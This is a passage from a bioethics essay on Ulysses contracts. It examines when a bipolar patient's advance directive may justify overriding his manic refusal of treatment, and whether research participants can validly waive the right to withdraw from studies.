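But mania produces stories too. During an episode, P may believe that he is an inspired scientist who has read every book ever written, including future ones, and that the hospital is monitoring him through a device in his head. In that story, his detention is the interruption. If a coherent story were enough to give a choice authority, his manic refusal might sometimes outweigh his earlier choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related criticism of the philosopher David DeGrazia, who suggested that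 people have more reason to care about a future stage of life if they see it as part of their own story. The entry notes that a person could just as easily work a stranger's life into their story without gaining the same reason to care about the stranger.

The story also has a second author, who may have the power to detain the first. Narrative therefore seems more useful for interpreting a directive than for justifying it. For example, it could help interpret a directive when the person claims, as Jessica did, to have written it while depressed.

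### Soft paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone for their own good. Soft paternalists would override only choices that a person makes without capacity, whereas hard paternalists would also override competent ones. Standing and Lawlor (2019), in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care*, use the example of a man who is about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in time, a passer-by may pull him back. Once he knows about the damage and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist must let him go. The equivalent argument for P is:

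1. Others may stop a person from coming to serious harm through a choice they cannot make competently, until they can.
2. Refusing treatment during mania is likely to harm P seriously, and he cannot make that choice competently.
3. Treatment would prevent much of the harm and would do him less harm itself.

So staff may treat P despite his refusal, until he regains capacity.

The man on the bridge needs only a piece of information, so the interference is over in a minute. P has already heard about the dangers but cannot apply them to himself, so staff have to wait for him to recover, perhaps for a month. The third premise has to be strong enough to justify holding and medicating him for that long.

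This argument also doesn't depend on a directive. It would equally allow staff to treat a manic patient who had never written one, which many countries' laws already permit. P's directive adds his own judgment of the harms. A psychiatrist might overrate the damage of a spending spree and underrate the damage of being locked up, but P has been through both and has compared them. Gergel and Owen accordingly call the compulsion "self-sanctioned", and Stephenson and colleagues found eight articles that defend or discuss a similar idea under the name of self-paternalism. By the same reasoning, if someone who has experienced detention decides, when well, that they would rather endure an episode, doctors have good evidence that detention would do that person more harm than good.

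Soft paternalism and the one-decision version of precedent autonomy make a stronger case together than either does alone. Soft paternalism explains why staff may interfere with P at all, and precedent autonomy explains why his standards, rather than theirs, should decide when and how. Authenticity and narrative help staff work out what those standards are.

### Consent that has gone stale

P may have signed his directive years ago. In ordinary medicine a patient can withdraw consent up to the last moment, so some critics think the consent in a directive has expired by the time anyone uses it. But if P has lost capacity, he cannot validly withdraw his consent or renew it. Still, one respondent in the study by Gergel and colleagues pointed out that a person's wishes could change between signing and falling ill without anyone recording it.

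Standing and Lawlor answer by comparing two cases involving a man called Jack. In the first, Jack makes an appointment to cancel his Ulysses contract and explains why. In the second, the police have arrested him, a friend reports that he has stopped his medication, and he insists to a psychiatrist that he no longer needs it. Standing and Lawlor argue that someone who had really changed his mind would have revised the contract earlier, but they underestimate how easily people put off paperwork.

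They also discuss a better test, which the bioethicist Ryan Spellecy took from Michael Bratman's theory of planning. People do not drop a plan whenever a stronger desire comes along, so a genuine change of mind involves rationally reconsidering the plan, and a powerful wish to be left alone is not enough. Assessors could look for signs that P had reconsidered while he was well, such as a conversation with his nurse or a letter to one of his children. If they found any, they should not enforce the directive, even if he had never formally cancelled it. A rule that counts only written revocation, like the Dutch one, protects a directive against manic refusals but could also lead assessors to disregard that conversation.

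### Is the manic person someone else?

All these arguments assume that the man who wrote the directive and the man in the doorway are the same person. If they are different people, the writer has no more right to commit the man in the doorway to hospital than a neighbour would. Stephenson and colleagues found 15 articles, including work by Dresser and by the philosophers Jennifer Radden and Michael Quante, that raised a problem with giving a past self's wishes priority over a present self's. In the most radical version of the problem, the two selves are different people.

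This version draws on the view that psychological links make someone the same person over time. Derek Parfit gave the best-known modern account in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He starts with direct connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or continuing to hold a belief or desire. A person is strongly connected to themselves the next day if at least half the usual number of these connections hold. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of a particular day when she was five, but a chain of strongly connected days links her to the child she was then. On Parfit's account, a later person is the same as an earlier one if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with the earlier person in the same way. The last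 condition matters if a mind can be copied.

Mania does not break the chain. It usually builds up gradually, and each morning P remembers the day before, knows his children, speaks the same language and has the same skills. Gergel and Owen stress that even at the height of an episode he recognises himself as P and remembers his life, including earlier episodes. Some of his values, inhibitions and beliefs about himself change. That is a large change, but on Parfit's account he is still P.

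Parfit also thought that identity matters less than the connections themselves, which come in degrees. Jeff McMahan argues that the weaker the connections between two stages of a life, the less reason a person at one stage has to be concerned for himself at the other, which could have implications for advance decisions. A critic could therefore accept that P is one person but still say that, when well, he is too distant from his manic self to decide for him. But P before the episode is very closely connected to P after it, so the man who wrote the directive will live with the consequences either way: the debts and the empty flat if he is left alone, or the memory of the detention if he is treated.

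Taking the identity objection literally would have strange results. Successful treatment would end the existence of a manic person who had lived for a few months, and P would owe money that somebody else had spent. Defenders of directives should also be careful with the idea that illness makes someone a different person. P's family describe him that way when he is ill, and many survey respondents said much the same of themselves as a reason for supporting self-binding. If it were literally true, it would be the best argument against self-binding. Gergel and colleagues suggest that some of this language may be deliberate exaggeration, used by people to distance themselves from how they behave when ill.

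Gergel and Owen distinguish two senses of personhood. The first is a person's values and beliefs, which he may reasonably regard as interrupted during mania. The second is his standing as a human being with legal rights, which continues throughout. Staff who act on his directive therefore owe him the same protections as any other patient.

### Six conditions

The strongest case for overriding a refusal combines soft paternalism with precedent autonomy, and it holds only under certain conditions:

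1. The same person exists before, during and after the episode. Otherwise the writer is disposing of somebody else's life.
2. The impairment causes the refusal. If P turns down a particular drug because it once made him ill, and would turn it down when well, his loss of capacity is no reason to force it on him.
3. The person has experienced the state before. Standing and Lawlor would allow a contract only after earlier relapses, and only for treatment that the person has tried and found effective. They leave the number of relapses open and admit that the rule may seem unfair to people worried about their first.
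4. The person whom staff override is the one who benefits, by their own standards. A rest for the relatives or a quieter street is not enough.
5. Staff can expect the person to regain capacity. P will then care again about what the directive protected, and will be free to cancel it. Without recovery, the dispute over dementia returns in full.
6. No gentler option would work.

The last condition can rule out force even when the others are met. Scholten and colleagues imagine Daniel, a 23-year-old with schizophrenia whose directive asks for one of two named drugs if he becomes psychotic. On admission he shouts that the psychiatrist wants to poison him. They think the team has strong reason to get him to take the medicine he chose, but they doubt that forcing it on him would do more good than harm. They would break off the interview, let him calm down and try again later.

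Their other example is Debby, who has bipolar disorder and whose crisis plan asks staff to keep her away from her ex-husband. During a manic episode, she threatens to leave hospital unless they let him in. If persuasion fails, Scholten and colleagues would consider a supervised visit. This departs from her plan, but it is closer to what she wanted than letting her leave and meet him alone.

Neither Daniel nor Debby had asked for force. P has, after experiencing it many times, which makes force easier to justify in his case. But he asked for it as a way of getting treatment he would otherwise refuse. If one of his children can talk him into coming to hospital that evening, staff have no reason to use force.

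## Can someone be held to the directive while still able to decide?

The case for overriding P's refusal has depended on his having lost capacity, but he asks to go into hospital at the start of an episode, "even if I seem to still have some control". Taken literally, this is a capacity-insensitive directive, which would let staff detain him while he could still make the decision himself.

### The timing problem

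Mania usually builds gradually, so it is hard to say exactly when someone loses capacity. The episode below is invented, but most of P's behaviour in it comes from his own list of warning signs.

| Day | What P does | Can he decide about treatment? | What prompt treatment could still save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sleeps five hours instead of eight and feels rested | Yes | Everything |
| 3 | Talks fast and phones his children at midnight about philosophy | Yes | Everything |
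| 5 | Sleeps three hours and plans a trip. He tells a visiting nurse that he has bipolar disorder, that an episode once cost him his car, that he has had weeks like this that came to nothing, and that he will take tablets if he gets worse | Yes | Nearly everything |
| 8 | Brings strangers home. He agrees that this went badly before but says these people are different | Doubtful | Most of his belongings |
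| 11 | Gives a stranger his keys and says the doctors have the wrong diagnosis | No | Some of his belongings |
| 14 | Sits in an empty flat | No | Very little |

Under a capacity-sensitive directive, staff could treat P by force from day 11. If the assessment and the search for a bed took three days, the directive would spare him very little. A capacity-insensitive directive would let staff act on day 5, when treatment may also work better. Standing and Lawlor cite research in which earlier intervention led to a shorter and less intense recovery.

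According to Gergel and Owen, the Dutch law of 2008 came about because service-user organisations wanted people to be able to secure compulsory treatment before they met the ordinary criteria of immediate risk. Nobody seems to know how long people usually keep capacity after the first signs. If it is a day, the dispute matters little, but if it is a week, as in the table, P could lose his flat in that time.

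### Arguments for enforcing it

The philosopher John Davis defends enforcing a directive even against a competent refusal. Gergel and Owen consider his account close to their own picture of the self. Davis understands autonomy as the power to shape one's circumstances over time. P will live with the results of whatever staff do on day 5, and for most of that time he will want what he wants when well. On Davis's account, enforcing the directive would therefore give P more control over his life than doing as he says that afternoon.

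Davis's argument depends on two claims, that P's ordinary wishes will return and last, and that control gained later can make up for control taken away now. The first is reasonable to assume in bipolar disorder, but the second is doubtful. Suppose a woman has wanted for years to marry her fiancé, calls off the wedding that morning, and would have been glad within a week if she had gone through with it. Nobody may force her to marry, however reliable that prediction is. A defender of Davis has to explain how P differs from her, and the obvious answer, that illness is distorting his judgement, leads back towards a test of capacity.

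In the dissertation *Ulysses Contracts* (2002), Ryan Spellecy uses planning theory to answer the charge of paternalism. Spellecy argues that the charge depends on a faulty model of practical reasoning, in which people act on their strongest desire in light of their beliefs. On that model, P's latest desire counts as his will. But if plans have the special standing that Bratman gives them, someone who enforces P's plan against a passing desire respects his reasoning.

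This works only if a plan stays in force when someone drops it without rationally reconsidering it, and if other people are then allowed to carry it out against the planner. Spellecy's example, which Standing and Lawlor quote, is a problem for both claims. Lucy, a microbiology professor with schizophrenia, stops her medication from time to time because she has gone so long without a relapse that she thinks she no longer needs it. She has reconsidered her plan, but badly, since the medication keeps her well. To enforce a contract against her, an assessor would have to rule that her reasoning was not good enough. Standing and Lawlor hope the test can avoid value judgements by ignoring what the person decides, yet they would enforce a contract if the person's desires seriously conflicted with that person's fundamental plans.

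The second claim is even weaker. Spellecy also considers such contracts for quitting smoking and for painful physiotherapy after an operation. A smoker who lights up without thinking has abandoned his plan irrationally, but few people would want nurses to take the cigarette from him by force.

Addiction, however, provides a clear case of someone who can decide and still wants to be stopped. In *Making a Clean Break* (2008), Andreou argues that Ulysses contracts have an important role when addictive behaviour comes from certain problematic patterns of preference. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (2022), Andreou thinks these contracts are particularly appropriate when a person wants to reach a long-term goal but always prefers to leave the effort to their future self. Andreou's example is saving for retirement, and the same thing can happen with drink.

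Suppose a drink gives a man 10 points of pleasure and later does 20 points of harm to his health, and he counts anything that doesn't happen today at 40% of its value. Tonight the pleasure is worth 10 points to him and the harm only 8, so he drinks. When he thinks about next Friday, the pleasure is worth 4 points and the harm 8, so he wants to be sober then. But when Friday comes, the values are 10 and 8 again, and he drinks. Bell's (2015) *Thwarting the diseased will* connects Ulysses contracts with the idea of a rational present self who restrains an irrational future one. That idea doesn't fit this man, because he weighs things the same way every evening and would pass a capacity test on any of them.

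A contract suits him only if he still wants to be sober in the long run when he refuses help. P on day 5 doesn't fit this pattern, because he doubts that an episode is coming at all, rather than leaving the effort to his future self. *Addiction, Competence and Coercion* (2014) argues that standard competence tests miss the ability that addiction takes away, the ability to regulate consumption. It still finds that treatment against a person's will is rarely justified, even for addiction, because the addiction must be extremely severe and the threatened harm great.

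### Spiralling

Standing and Lawlor directly address P's situation on day 5. They use "spiralling" for the period when symptoms suggest that a relapse is coming, and point out that many spiralling patients would still pass a test of competence, their word for capacity. They think staff should by default follow the contract rather than the refusal during that period.

One of their reasons is that competence comes in degrees, so a person can be competent both when signing and when refusing, but less so when refusing. Staff could then compare the two levels, or require more competence than usual from a patient who wants to set aside a carefully made contract. Comparing the levels would justify too much, since almost everyone decides less well when tired or upset, and nobody thinks that decisions they made when thinking more clearly may be forced on them at such times. Raising the threshold is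 more plausible, because people commonly expect more of someone who is making a difficult or dangerous decision. But P would then lose his right to refuse at a level of ability at which another patient would keep hers, and the justification would have to be that he had asked for this himself.

Standing and Lawlor also retell the story of Ulysses. In their version he is alone on an automated ship, tied to the mast, and only a controller on shore can release him. Under the Sirens' spell, he acknowledges that everyone who has tried to reach them has died, but says this proves only that the attempt is very risky, and that he can't think of a better death. He might well pass a competence test. Most readers will still want the controller to refuse to release him, and Standing and Lawlor conclude that opposing such contracts in every case is the radical position.

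The example is a good one, but the controller knows that the spell is affecting Ulysses, that he will die if released, and that the spell will wear off once the ship has passed. The nurse who visits P on day 5 knows none of the equivalent facts for certain. Suppose that signs like P's turn into a full episode seven times in ten if nobody intervenes. If staff always acted on day 5, three in ten of the people they detained would be able to decide for themselves and right that no episode was coming. A perfect capacity assessment would not prevent this mistake, because the error is in predicting an episode.

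Their last argument addresses doctors who may think it worse to force treatment on P than to let him relapse, because doing harm is usually worse than allowing it. Standing and Lawlor accept the general rule but deny that it settles every case. A father who lets his baby starve does as much wrong as one who smothers her, because she depends on him and he has a duty to feed her. Likewise, they say, a doctor who ignores a deteriorating patient's contract neglects someone who is vulnerable and depends on medical staff. They admit that this argument alone yields only a stalemate between two wrongs. It may not yield even that, because a baby cannot refuse food, whereas a capable adult's refusal ordinarily ends the doctor's duty to treat. Whether P's refusal does so on day 5 is the point in dispute.

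### Slavery, paternalism and changing one's mind

The comparison with slavery rests on John Stuart Mill's argument against enforcing a contract to become a slave. People honour voluntary agreements out of respect for a person's freedom to choose, and a slavery contract would end that freedom. In the articles that Stephenson and colleagues reviewed, some critics conclude for the same reason that self-binding directives are void.

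Standing and Lawlor reply that their contracts restrict a person only for a time and only in certain circumstances. This seems right, since six weeks in hospital is not slavery and P can tear up the directive afterwards, but Mill's argument still matters for who decides when the restriction ends. Standing and Lawlor would let P revoke the contract provided he is neither incompetent nor spiralling. On day 5 the staff think he is spiralling, and they may take his wish to revoke as another symptom. If the people who want to treat him also decide whether his revocation counts, he cannot get out until they let him go. A fixed time limit and a quick independent review would give him a way out that doesn't depend on them.

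The more usual objection is that holding P to the directive is hard paternalism. Standing and Lawlor deny this using the previous section's example of the man on the damaged bridge, but they apply it to a patient who still has capacity. They argue that staff cannot tell whether P has changed his mind or is spiralling, so they may interfere until they find out. But the passer-by lets the man go as soon as he has heard about the damage, whatever he then decides, whereas staff would keep P until treatment had restored his earlier opinion. If P had capacity on day 5, that is several weeks of hard paternalism.

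P did choose the interference himself, and some writers call this self-paternalism. Lundahl and colleagues answer that the clinician still has to detain, restrain or medicate someone who now objects, and is medically and legally responsible for doing so. *Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe 2023) distinguishes interfering with people who are mistaken by their own standards from interfering with people who are mistaken only by someone else's. This helps to explain why overriding P may seem less offensive, since staff who followed the directive would be correcting him by his own standard. But capable adults often go wrong by their own standards, and nobody may detain a thrifty man to stop him buying a boat he will regret.

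People also have an interest in being able to change their minds. Bagchi, in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, argues that binding commitments favour older values and plans over updated ones, and that fickleness is a valuable feature of moral beings who have incomplete information. Since signing, P may have learned something from an admission that went badly, or he may be about to start a new job. Zak Kopeikin notes that Jennifer Radden counts both changing one's mind and binding oneself as expressions of autonomy. Even Dworkin held that a competent person's present choices override precedent autonomy.

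The most awkward challenge for this side is the test in *Binding the Self*, which is whether the earlier choice better expresses the values the person still holds. The test concerns values, not capacity, so it could favour the directive on day 5. P still cares about his children and his flat, which the directive protects. His disagreement with it is mostly about a fact, whether an episode has begun. He could be right about that, and the previous weeks that did not lead to an episode are evidence for him.

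The people most exposed to a directive that applies regardless of capacity also tend not to want one. The Bipolar UK survey analysed the reasons 565 people gave for their views on self-binding. Of the 38 who believed that they kept their capacity when unwell, 26 did not endorse it. These people need not sign a directive. But the high overall support for self-binding came mainly from people who thought that illness distorted their thinking, so it is poor evidence that patients want staff to override them when their thinking is not distorted.

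### Borderline personality disorder

Lundahl and colleagues studied people with borderline personality disorder, who usually keep their capacity in a crisis. Their emotions change rapidly, they find distress very hard to bear, and many harm themselves to manage their feelings. Psychiatrists in Stockholm described patients who came to an emergency unit and would enter hospital only if staff detained them, because they feared that they could not otherwise resist suicidal impulses. Most of the psychiatrists in the two studies recognised the practice, although Swedish mental health law does not provide for it.

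Lundahl and colleagues oppose it because they think staff may use compulsion only with good reason to believe both that the patient lacks capacity at the time and that the care will help. They think both are in doubt for these patients, who can generally reason and respond to persuasion even in a crisis. Clinical guidelines advise against compulsory care for them, and against hospital stays of more than a few days. If staff take over, patients get less practice in coping with crises. Granting detention in response to a threat of suicide may also teach them to make such threats.

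The evidence of harm is less firm than the principle. Studies have linked emergency visits and admissions with later suicide risk in this group, but people in greater danger also use these services more, which could explain the link. Lundahl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether a very short detention, such as one until the next day, has these effects. A clinician facing a frightened patient at night might reasonably give that uncertainty more weight than they do.

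| | Mania in bipolar disorder | Borderline personality disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity in a crisis | Usually lost as the episode worsens | Usually kept |
| Awareness of the problem | Often lost | Usually kept |
| Between crises | Recovery, often for long periods | Crises may follow one another closely |
| Effect of hospital treatment | Likely to help | Uncertain, possibly harmful |
| What the person asks for | Treatment in a later episode, despite refusing it then | Detention now, against impulses expected very soon |

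A capacity-sensitive directive would rarely take effect for someone with borderline personality disorder, because they would rarely lose capacity. A person who asks to be detained is, at that moment, willing to come in, so staff can offer them a voluntary bed and agree with them on limits to leave. Lundahl and colleagues do not count this arrangement as a Ulysses contract because it depends on the person's continued cooperation.

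They take no position on other diagnoses and allow that self-paternalism might justify these contracts where an episode brings a loss of competence, as in mania. Their argument therefore does not challenge P's directive on day 11. On day 5 he resembles the patients they discuss more than his diagnosis suggests, because he can still decide and nobody can be sure that detaining him would help.

### What staff can do instead

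P's own list of warning signs may close part of the gap if assessors use it in a personalised capacity assessment. On day 8 he says that his new friends are different. If his directive records that he says this every time, assessors may recognise a loss of capacity they would otherwise have missed until day 11. The list can't help on day 5 if he really is able to decide. Assessors who used it to find him incapable anyway would in effect be enforcing a capacity-insensitive directive.

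Under Standing and Lawlor's default rule, staff would follow the contract unless they had enough evidence that P had genuinely changed his mind. Lundahl and colleagues point out that doctors must ordinarily presume a patient competent unless they can show otherwise, even if the patient's competence is slightly reduced. Reversing that presumption would leave P to prove his sincerity to people who had come to take him to hospital. A narrower presumption is easier to defend. The directive would settle the matter only when a careful assessment left real doubt about capacity, as on day 8. P's clear answers to the nurse on day 5 would rebut this presumption.

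A short compulsory assessment would let staff act on day 5 without treating him. Ontario already allows a grantor to authorise force for this purpose. The bridge example also supports it, because staff would hold P only as long as it took to find out whether he could decide. The assessment should last hours, not the 28 days that English law allows, and should not include medication. If staff found that he could decide, they would leave and could assess him again on day 8.

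Even a short assessment can be frightening, as Jessica found, although she wanted her directive to be used. Assessment could also become another way to detain P. Some writers have suggested that clinicians "play for time" with suicidal borderline patients by making lengthy capacity assessments. Lundahl and colleagues reply that there is no evidence that these patients lack capacity merely because they are in crisis or suicidal, or that a finding of incapacity helps them. P's directive should therefore limit the length and number of assessments. Standing and Lawlor adapt Rebecca Dresser's idea that the writer should state when others must set the directive aside, for example if enforcing it would take more than a certain level of restraint. P could let staff drive him to an assessment but not hold him down.

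Support without force, which might include daily visits, an offer of medication, or a few nights at a relative's home, can begin on day 1. P can also arrange to limit his access to his property instead of agreeing to be detained. Andreou discusses precommitment devices, which make abandoning a chosen course impossible or strongly discourage it. While well, P could give his car keys and bank card to one of his children and agree that he would get them back a week after asking. If he asked on day 5, he would have to wait until day 12, and by then assessors would have seen him again. Whether his child could lawfully keep them if he insisted on having them back sooner would depend on local law, but waiting a week for them is a much smaller imposition than spending a week on a ward.

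None of this would stop P from bringing strangers home on day 8. If staff respect his refusal for as long as he can still decide, he may lose some of what he wrote the directive to protect. Preventing that loss would mean detaining him in the good weeks as well.

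## Can a research participant give up the right to withdraw?

P wants staff to hold him to a choice about his own treatment. In 1982 the *Hastings Center Report*, a bioethics journal, published the case of J.S., who might have wanted researchers to hold him to his choice to join an experiment. J.S. was 24 and had schizophrenia. The antipsychotic Prolixin controlled his psychosis but gave him tardive dyskinesia, a progressive disorder that made his legs, arms and tongue move uncontrollably. His therapist heard of an experimental programme that might reduce the movements, and J.S. signed the consent forms. The programme began by stopping all his medication. Without Prolixin he became psychotic again and refused the experimental drug.

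According to Futility Closet's short retelling, *The Ulysses Contract*, the research unit's lawyer decided that J.S.'s earlier consent did not override his refusal, and the unit withdrew him. When he was back on Prolixin and learned what had happened, he begged for another chance. Winston, Winston, Appelbaum and colleagues (1982), in *Can a Subject Consent to a ‘Ulysses Contract’?*, ask whether someone like J.S. could bind himself beforehand. In research, such an agreement is a waiver of withdrawal, in which a participant agrees in advance not to leave a study, or to leave only on set conditions.

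J.S. faced a problem that P does not. Prolixin kept him well enough to consent, but he had to stop taking it before he could start the experimental drug. Once he stopped, he became too ill to make the decision and refused the new drug. If staff must respect that refusal every time, he can never take the drug, however much he wants it when he is well.

### What the codes require

The judges at the trial of Nazi doctors set out the Nuremberg Code in 1947. Under its ninth point, a participant may end an experiment on reaching a physical or mental state "where continuation of the experiment seems to him impossible". The participant judges whether this has happened, but boredom alone does not qualify. *The evolution of withdrawal*, an article about research with stored tissue and data, contrasts this clause with the later view that people can leave without giving a reason.

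The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in 2024, requires doctors to tell participants that they can withdraw consent at any time without reprisal. Under the declaration, researchers should also respect the dissent of someone who cannot consent but can still express a view. By that rule, J.S.'s refusal would count even though he was psychotic.

Under the Common Rule, the US regulations for federally funded research, researchers must tell participants that they may stop at any time without penalty or loss of benefits they are otherwise entitled to. The current text also bars consent forms that waive participants' legal rights or appear to. Where appropriate, researchers must explain what happens if someone leaves and how to end their participation in an orderly way. For example, a person leaving a drug trial might have to come off the drug gradually, but this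 is for their protection and does not oblige them to stay in the trial.

### Three ways to bind a participant

A waiver could mean that the participant cannot leave, and researchers are allowed to hold her there or complete the procedures by force. It could mean that she can leave but loses a deposit or pays a fine. Or it could be only a promise to stay, which gives her a moral duty that nobody enforces.

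An unenforced duty to stay is the easiest to accept. Robert Levine suggested that people may always leave a study because taking part is a favour. *The Right to Withdraw from Research* (Schaefer and Wertheimer, 2010) answers, as Levine himself conceded, that a favour can create obligations. Nobody has to help a friend move a bureau, but a helper who lets go halfway down the stairs has done something wrong. Similarly, someone who has taken an experimental drug may owe the researchers the follow-up blood test. She can still have a right to skip it, since people often have a right to do things they ought not to do. Schaefer and Wertheimer would let researchers ask why she is leaving and consider a history of withdrawals when choosing people for later studies. They are less sure about persuasion, which can become bullying when one side has more knowledge and status.

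In a 2005 article, *Research Participation and the Right to Withdraw*, Sarah Edwards argued from Kantian premises that participants may agree to meet a condition or pay a penalty if they leave. Losing a bonus is different from paying a penalty, and Schaefer and Wertheimer think researchers may pay people only if they finish, just as a client need not pay for half a portrait. Some institutions limit how much of the payment can depend on finishing, because a large final payment might keep someone in a study that she would otherwise leave. Schaefer and Wertheimer object only if the money distorts her judgement of the risks. Researchers can already use completion payments, which for most studies give them much of what they would want from a waiver.

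Courts almost never enforce an agreement that gives a person no way to leave. In the English case *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the singer Johanna Wagner had promised to perform at Benjamin Lumley's theatre in London, then accepted a better offer from a rival. The court forbade her to sing for the rival but recognised that it could not make her sing for Lumley. Courts avoid such orders because money usually compensates the other party well enough, a judge can hardly supervise a reluctant performance, and making someone work for a person she wants to leave comes close to forced labour. American law takes a similar approach. Courts do order people to complete some sales, typically of land, but this requires a transfer of title and no physical restraint of the seller.

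Schaefer and Wertheimer therefore treat physical force as already ruled out and argue only about penalties. Force is a more realistic possibility for J.S., because staff on a psychiatric ward have legal powers to detain patients and medicate them over their objections. A waiver that gave researchers the same powers could be enforced in the same building, perhaps by the same people.

### The finger clip

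In *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, Chwang (2008) argues that people are sometimes morally permitted to waive the right to leave a study. He imagines a safe drug that raises blood oxygen levels. Volunteers take it and wear a finger clip for five minutes while a machine measures the effect. The drug is so expensive that the researcher cannot afford to lose a single volunteer's data, so she cannot run the study without a guarantee that everyone will stay.

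Chwang first argues that enforcing an agreement is not wrongful coercion merely because one side has come to regret it, since otherwise no landlord could hold a tenant to a lease. He also thinks that defenders of the right to withdraw face a dilemma. If autonomy is unimportant, it is unclear why people should have the right at all. If it is important, they should be free to give the right up. Finally, he argues that a ban on waiving it can harm the people it is meant to protect, because volunteers who would have benefited from a study lose that benefit if the study never takes place.

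Suppose a volunteer signs, takes the drug, panics after three minutes and reaches for the clip. Most of Chwang's comparisons do not support stopping her. A tenant who leaves early owes the remaining rent, but the landlord may not lock him in the flat. Chwang also compares a participant who is harmed after being refused permission to leave with someone who is paid to paint a house, is not allowed to back out and then gets hurt. He thinks neither case would be a genuine scandal. The client may demand the money back, but it would be a scandal if he kept a frightened painter on the ladder by force.

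Chwang says that if people may give up the right altogether, they may also agree to a penalty for using it. But a penalty could be acceptable even if giving up the right is not, and his examples mainly support the penalty. In the study he describes, the researcher could remind the panicking volunteer of her promise and perhaps charge her something for the wasted drug. The charge would have to be modest, because a debt she could never repay would keep her in the study almost as effectively as locking her in.

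American rules might not allow even that. The review board that approves a study can change what researchers tell participants about leaving if the risk is minimal and the study could not practicably go ahead otherwise. Chwang's study seems to meet both conditions. But the change must not adversely affect participants' rights, and the board can never allow a consent form that makes people waive legal rights. Chwang argues only about what is morally permissible.

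### Longer, riskier and more intrusive studies

Chwang does not claim that his conclusion would survive if the details of the case changed much. Schaefer and Wertheimer's account of why the right exists helps to explain which details matter. They give five grounds for it:

- **Unequal information.** Researchers know far more about a trial than the people who join it, even after a careful consent process.
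- **Uncertainty.** Nobody can tell beforehand how unpleasant a procedure will feel to a particular person.
- **No way to spread the risk.** Researchers can recruit extra people to allow for dropouts, but a participant cannot protect herself by joining a large number of trials.
- **Bodily integrity.** Society protects people's bodies more strictly than their property, so nobody should have to choose between a needle and a fine.
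- **Public trust.** People are more willing to support research if they know that participants can leave.

Longer studies increase the uncertainty, and riskier studies make the unequal information more dangerous. The table applies these grounds to Chwang's study, two that Schaefer and Wertheimer imagine, and one invented example.

| Study | What the participant would have to complete | Main new concern | What she could reasonably agree to |
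|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen test | Five minutes wearing a finger clip | | A modest penalty |
| Questionnaires after an experimental treatment | Three questionnaires over a year | Length | A refundable deposit |
| Blood tests after an experimental drug | Two blood draws over six months | A needle | A completion payment, and perhaps a small penalty |
| Six weeks living in a research unit | A spinal tap every week | Pain, isolation and risk | A completion payment |

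Schaefer and Wertheimer find the questionnaires the most persuasive case for a penalty for withdrawing. Participants want the treatment, which they can get only in the trial, and the study is worthless unless they answer questions 1, 6 and 12 months after it ends. They can leave freely before the last treatment, and after that they only have to fill in the questionnaires. A deposit, returned on completion, would suit both sides. Schaefer and Wertheimer still leave open whether regulators should allow it, because a rule written for such cases might also permit worse ones. They compare this to the complete ban on sexual relationships between psychotherapists and patients. A few such relationships might be harmless, but neither the therapist nor the patient is well placed to know which.

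P has been through about twenty admissions and knows what he is asking for, but a first-time volunteer for the six-week study has no comparable experience. By the fourth spinal tap, she may have headaches and feel lonely in a way that no consent form could have conveyed. Someone who has completed two such studies is in a better position to promise to finish a third, but she still can't know how she will feel this time. Unlike P, she would also be able to decide for herself on the day she asked to leave.

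### Why the right might be inalienable

A right is inalienable if its holder cannot validly give it up. McConnell (2010), in *The Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, argues that the right to withdraw is inalienable, and answers Chwang among others. McConnell argues that participants have interests other than safety, even in a survey. Someone who has already answered the questions may come to object to the study on moral grounds and not want to be complicit in it. The same is true in Chwang's finger-clip case, although the clip could not physically harm the volunteer. If she learned after three minutes that the sponsor intended to use the drug in a way she thought wicked, she would have a serious reason to stop.

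Another argument is that if people could sign the right away, researchers could put a waiver in every consent form. Schaefer and Wertheimer compare the right to the minimum wage, which would protect nobody if employers could ask applicants to accept less. Chwang doubts that this would happen. People need jobs but rarely need to join a study, and researchers already struggle to recruit, so he thinks participants have the stronger bargaining position. He admits that the evidence for this is indirect, and he makes exceptions for full-time research volunteers and for people whose last hope of treatment is a trial.

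Those exceptions matter because waivers would be easiest to impose on these people. A healthy student can easily decline to take part if she dislikes the form, but J.S. had a worsening disorder and only one programme that might help. Schaefer and Wertheimer point out that participants usually cannot negotiate the terms of consent and can only accept the form or decline to take part. Their argument does not show that every waiver is invalid, but it is a good reason for the law to refuse to recognise waivers, except perhaps in a few low-risk types of study.

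Resnik and Parasidis defend the American ban on giving up legal rights in *Waiving legal rights in research*. They call the ban soft paternalism because it protects people from health and legal decisions that they may not fully understand. This stretches the term's usual meaning, since many of the people protected have capacity, though someone with general capacity can still misread a particular form. They would make an exception where a comprehensive scheme compensates anyone injured in a study and asks participants to give up some legal rights in return. Those participants would exchange one protection for another, whereas someone who waived the right to leave might get only a place in the study in return.

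### Lifelong monitoring after an animal transplant

Spillman and Sade proposed in 2007 that people who receive animal organs in a trial should have to give up the right to withdraw from lifelong surveillance, and compared this to a Ulysses contract. An animal virus could infect the recipient and spread to other people, perhaps years later. Surgeons have since transplanted hearts and kidneys from gene-edited pigs into several patients, and doctors found a pig virus in the first man to receive such a heart.

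Suppose a woman with a pig kidney has been well for twelve years. She is tired of blood tests and refuses further monitoring, though she understands the danger. A Ulysses contract is a poor comparison, because her judgement is unimpaired and the tests mainly protect other people. Protecting others is a separate reason to require the tests, and Schaefer and Wertheimer allow that the right to withdraw may not apply if leaving would threaten other people's health. The authorities would have grounds to test her if she were likely to be carrying a dangerous virus, even if she had signed nothing. But her earlier agreement would be a weak basis for decades of compulsory tests if the danger were slight.

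The waiver still warns the recipient before the operation that the tests are a condition of getting the kidney. It also makes it unfair for her to take the kidney and then refuse the tests, because she cannot give the kidney back. That seems to establish a duty to take the tests, and perhaps to justify a penalty for refusing. But to draw her blood by force, the authorities would need evidence that she was a danger to others at the time.

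### When the purpose is knowledge

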